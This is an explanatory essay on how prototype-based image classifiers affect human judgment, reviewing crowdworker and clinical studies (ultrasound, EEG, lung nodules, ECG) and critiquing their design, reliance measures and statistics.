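Respondents' choices were related to the features they expected to matter. For example, those who expected stripes to identify a tiger or a zebra were more likely to prefer ProtoPNet. People can therefore prefer an explanation because it highlights what they would look at themselves, even if the classifier doesn't use it. Respondents who had used explanation methods before showed a stronger preference for ProtoPNet, while those who hadn't preferred ACE.

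### What people prefer and how well they do

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers interviewed 20 users of the Merlin bird identification app and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. Participants liked the idea of prototypes and preferred explanations that pointed to parts of the bird, which resemble the way people identify birds. Ten found the heatmaps too coarse and uninformative, and one asked about a highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" But three thought heatmaps helped them see how the AI had made a mistake.

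These preferences are good evidence of what users want from an explanation, but a mock-up can show a clear field mark that a trained network might never learn. In the experiments on resemblance, people rejected most of the matches that real part-prototype networks made.

HIVE's participants also wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead of the one they had just seen. On average, they required it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

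These figures depend heavily on how accurate the explained model was, so they are a poor measure of how much people valued an explanation. For high-risk uses, participants in the agreement task asked for 5.1 points more than ProtoTree's accuracy on birds and 17.5 points more than BagNet's on ImageNet. The second figure is larger because BagNet was right only 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.7 percent for ProtoTree. The accuracies participants required were similar, at 86.8 percent for ProtoTree and 84.2 percent for BagNet. Across the six combinations of method and dataset, the required accuracy was always between 84 and 89 percent. People seem to have had a target accuracy in mind, whatever explanation they had seen.

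A better question would compare two equally accurate models, one with real explanations and one with random ones. If people demanded as much extra accuracy before giving up the random explanations as for the real ones, their answers would show that they like explanations in general.

Participants also overestimated how well they understood the models. On a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", they rated their understanding at 3.7 on average after reading about the method and 3.8 after the task. The average fell to 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody wrote the opposite.

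Participants' ratings of their own understanding poorly predicted which method they would do well with. In the distinction task on birds, participants initially rated their understanding of ProtoPNet at 4.1, the highest of any study in HIVE, and of Grad-CAM at 3.4, one of the lowest. Yet on correctly classified photographs, Grad-CAM users chose the right class far more often than ProtoPNet users. The Grad-CAM group was also the only one whose average rating rose after participants saw their scores.

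## Testing prototypes with experts who make the decision themselves

Most participants in the bird studies couldn't identify the species, so they could only judge the model. A radiologist can examine the scan, form an opinion and treat the model's prediction as a second opinion. Researchers therefore measure whether doctors' final decisions are more accurate with the model's help than without it. Random guessing, the baseline in HIVE, is too low here because experts already do better than that on their own.

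### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A test with experts needs three conditions. Experts first decide unaided, then with the model's prediction, and then with the prediction and its prototypes. If their accuracy in these conditions is $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, the total benefit of the model is

$$A_3-A_1=(A_2-A_1)+(A_3-A_2)$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of the prediction, and the second is the effect of the prototypes. A study without the middle condition measures only their sum. If the model is much more accurate than the doctors, that sum will be large even when the prototypes are random patches, because doctors can improve by copying the model's answer.

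Doctors can't forget a prediction they have just seen, so researchers often keep the order of the conditions fixed and leave a break between sessions. Later scores may then improve because the doctors have practiced on the same cases. Using different cases in each condition avoids this, but one condition may get the harder cases. A better design divides the cases into three sets and the doctors into three groups, and rotates them so that every set appears in every condition.

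### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used all three conditions in a fixed order, at least 24 hours apart. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The model, a ProtoPNet, assigned each image to one of 13 age ranges, most of them two weeks wide. Its display showed four prototypes with heatmaps. According to the paper's supplement, these four accounted on average for 78.5 percent of the predicted class's total.

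| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's prediction reduced the clinicians' average error by 7.8 days (p = 0.008), and adding the prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days (p = 0.6). Without the middle condition, which showed the prediction alone, a reader could have credited the prototypes with the whole 9.2-day improvement. The clinicians became slightly more confident with the prototypes, but their trust in the model didn't rise.

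The p-value of 0.6 comes from a test that treats the two stages as if different people had taken part. The same ten people did both, so it is better to test each person's change. Nicolson and colleagues list these changes, which average −1.4 days with a standard deviation of 4.3. Testing them gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95 percent confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. The prototypes may therefore have helped noticeably or done slight harm. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because the clinicians were seeing the same images for the third time.

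Six clinicians improved when they saw the prototypes and four got worse. These five show how different the reactions were:

| Clinician | In the model's range, without prototypes | In the model's range, with prototypes | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

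Clinician 0 began to follow the model almost every time, and reported that the prototypes had improved trust and understanding. Clinician 8 lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped revealing its predictions. The model's average error on these images was only 9.4 days, so clinician 0's error fell and clinician 8's rose. Both changes could have happened without any insight into the prototypes. Clinicians 4 and 6 already agreed with the model every time, so the prototypes could change little. Only clinician 1 improved a great deal while still mostly disagreeing with the model, perhaps because the heatmaps showed where to look.

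The model alone was more accurate than the clinicians were with its help, even when they saw prototypes. A study should always report this comparison, because it shows whether people improve on the model's answers.

Clinicians who found the prototypes helpful tended to improve more (the correlation with the change in error was −0.74, p = 0.014). This may be a coincidence, because Nicolson and colleagues tested 47 such factors and found three with p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. No characteristic they recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

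The clinicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on each image with the prototypes and 17.2 seconds without them. The extra 2.4 seconds is very little time to compare four prototypes with an ultrasound image, though practice may have sped up the rest of the task.

### When it is right to follow the model

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and overruling a right one is under-reliance. These definitions are easy to apply to a diagnosis that is either right or wrong, but an age estimate is nearly always a few days off, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's estimate with the clinician's own unaided estimate.

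Write $y$ for the true age, $m$ for the model's estimate, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the clinician's estimates before and after seeing it. The clinician relied on the model if

$$|p_2-m|<|p_1-m|$$

and was right to do so if

$$|m-y|<|p_1-y|$$

Reliance is appropriate if both statements are true or both are false. It is over-reliance if only the first is true, and under-reliance if only the second is true.

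Suppose a fetus is 210 days old, a clinician first guesses 186 days, and the model's estimate is 219. These errors of 24 and 9 days are close to the study's averages. When shown the prediction alone, clinicians moved on average 65 percent of the way towards it, so this one would move from 186 to about 207, reducing the error to about 3 days. This is appropriate reliance because the model was closer to the truth than the first guess and the clinician moved towards it.

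The definition can also count a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true value is 210 days, the clinician first guesses 200, and the model predicts 222. Because the clinician's guess is closer than the model's, moving to 211 counts as over-reliance, even though it cuts the clinician's error from 10 days to one. Averaging two estimates often improves on both when one is too high and the other too low. Nicolson and colleagues point out that they are judging whether the clinician's behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. Researchers should therefore report both measures.

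By this measure, 65.8 percent of the clinicians' decisions were appropriate with the prediction alone and 69.2 percent with the prototypes, which is not a significant difference. These percentages should also be compared with the score of someone who always moves towards the model. That score is the share of images on which the model was closer to the truth than the person's own first guess. Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, that share may well be higher than 69.2 percent.

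### Reading brain recordings with a prototype beside them

The improvement was much larger in a study without the middle condition. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, tested a prototype network for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Eight people, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors but no EEG specialists, classified each of 100 recordings as a seizure, one of four seizure-like patterns, or something else. They did this once unaided and once with the model, two weeks apart.

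Participants' average accuracy on this task, which matters in intensive care, rose from 47 to 71 percent. They recognised 65 percent of seizures, up from 45 percent, and mistook 13 percent for "other", down from 25 percent.

But we can't tell how much the prototypes contributed, because when participants had the model's help, they saw a bar chart of its predictions and one similar recording, the prototype, at the same time. They may have relied mainly on the chart. In the preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), one participant called the probabilities useful, while another thought the AI was worst at finding comparable recordings. A third group of sessions with the chart alone would have shown how much the prototypes added.

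Barnett and colleagues handled the order of the sessions better than the ultrasound study did, because they randomly chose who would get help first. Among those who finished, the five who began unaided gained an average of 27 points from the model, and the three who began with help gained 20. If practice adds the same amount to everyone's second session, it accounts for about 3.5 points and the model for about 23.5. With so few people this is only a rough estimate, but practice can't explain most of the improvement.

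Everyone did better with the model, by 11 to 39 points. The smallest gain is significant only in the one-sided test that Barnett and colleagues used.

The recordings were also easier to classify than those from a normal day in a hospital. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings that experts largely agreed on, whereas two experts agreed on only 52 percent of recordings in the full collection. A model is likely to do well on clear cases, so copying its answers would be a good strategy. People would have more reason to examine the prototype on ambiguous recordings.

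### Convincing radiologists when the model is wrong

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. They deliberately included many errors by the model, Proto-Caps, which misjudged half of the nodules. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's prediction. For another 12, they also saw scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and an example nodule for each feature.

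When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the scores made little difference, but the radiologists were less accurate with the example nodules. This fits the finding that more explanation tended to raise their confidence in wrong predictions. *Proto-Caps* (2025), a later paper on the model, calls the explanations "persuasive".

The radiologists still liked the explanations. Five of the six said the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the examples did. Some used the explanations as a reminder of features they might have overlooked. That is useful, but it doesn't stop an example from making a wrong answer look reasonable.

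Gallée and colleagues give no significance tests for these results, and each display came with different nodules. Only six of the nodules shown with the full explanation had wrong predictions, so two unusually misleading ones could have produced the drop in accuracy. The study had no condition without the model, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done better unaided. They also worked from flat images instead of the adjustable three-dimensional scans they were used to, which may have made them easier to influence.

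Even if the effect is real, it needn't make the explanations harmful on balance. Suppose the example nodules raise accuracy by 5 points when the model is right and lower it by 20 when it is wrong. In a test with equal numbers of both, average accuracy falls by 7.5 points. But Proto-Caps is right about 93 percent of the time on ordinary test cases, where the average change would be

$$0.93\times 5-0.07\times 20\approx +3.3\ \text{points}$$

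A hospital might still reject the explanations if the extra errors were missed cancers, since these do far more harm than false alarms.

### How much a handful of experts can show

A study with few participants can detect a large effect. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) asked seven final-year medical students to judge two models' prototypes for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One model had learned its prototypes from unlabelled recordings and the other from the diagnoses.

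| | Learned without labels | Learned from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Prototype and new recording are a convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |

Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, which reveals more than the paper spells out. The test ranks the participants' individual differences, and with seven people the lowest p-value it can give is

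$$\frac{2}{2^7}\approx 0.0156$$

The test gives this p-value only if every participant favors the same model, so all seven students must have rated the first model's prototypes and matches more highly. With five participants, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.0625, so even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5 percent threshold.

The students preferred the prototypes from the model that was slightly less accurate on this dataset. Song and colleagues included only cases that both models had classified correctly, so the students' preferences don't show which prototypes would help a doctor catch an error.

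Small groups are much less useful for measuring the modest effect that prototypes are likely to have. In the ultrasound study, individual changes varied so much that a group of ten clinicians had a good chance of revealing an average effect only if it was at least about 4.3 days. Detecting the observed effect of 1.4 days would take about 80 clinicians. Adding images would help less than it did in the bird studies, because much of the variation seems to come from differences between people. If a clinician's error on an image typically shifted by 15 days from one stage to the next, chance would produce a spread of only about 1.9 days in clinicians' average changes over 65 images, well below the observed spread of 4.3 days.

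With one or two experts, a study can't separate the quality of the prototypes from the experts' personal taste. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a single radiologist judged 20 of 30 ProtoPNet matches clinically similar, but another might have accepted many more or fewer. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025), two radiologists found benign breast prototypes more acceptable than malignant ones, but they scored only five of each. Such checks can still reveal obviously bad prototypes before a proper test.

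The choice of experts also matters. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) describes a study with the same three conditions, in which six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease. The explanations were boxes around suspicious regions instead of prototypes. Three of the six were also authors of the paper, and they may have understood the model better than an ordinary user would or wanted it to succeed.

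Larger studies with doctors are possible. In *Care to Explain* (2024), 220 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some explanations were boxes around the suspicious area, and others were typical images of the disease, which are similar to prototypes. The type of explanation affected the physicians' diagnostic performance, although there was no evidence that it changed their confidence or how useful they found the AI. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues also found that physicians trusted the boxes more, whether or not the advice was correct. Because the advice was simulated, the researchers could control when it was wrong. But according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, the researchers also showed more classic images when the simulated confidence was high, which a trained network may not do.

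### From bird photographs to patients

The size of an effect found with crowdworkers is a poor predictor of how experts will behave. HIVE's participants accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, but when clinicians in the ultrasound study saw prototypes, they under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it. This doesn't prove that experts are more sceptical, because people can over-rely only when the model is worse than they are, which probably happened on a minority of the ultrasound images. A fair comparison would use the rate of over-reliance on those images alone.

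Poor resemblance seems to bother experts too. One sonographer complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, while the head in the new image lay in a different position. The medical students and the radiologist accepted a larger share of matches than the crowdworkers who judged birds, cars and animals. But they answered different questions about different images and had no second match to compare, so we can't conclude that medical prototypes are better.

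"Expert" also covers very different levels of skill. Sonographers are well qualified to date a pregnancy, but they normally do it by measuring, and nobody had trained these ten to do it by eye. The EEG readers were clinicians without specialist training. In both studies the participants had a lot to gain from the prediction itself, so the prototypes could add less.

Prototypes could matter more to a specialist who is as accurate as the model. Suppose both are right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18 percent of cases, and each will be right in half of those. The specialist will stay at 90 percent whether they always follow the model, always ignore it, or toss a coin when they disagree with it. A specialist who could always tell which of them was right would reach 99 percent. A study should therefore focus on the cases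 where specialists disagree with the model, and compare how often they resolve the disagreement correctly with and without the prototypes.
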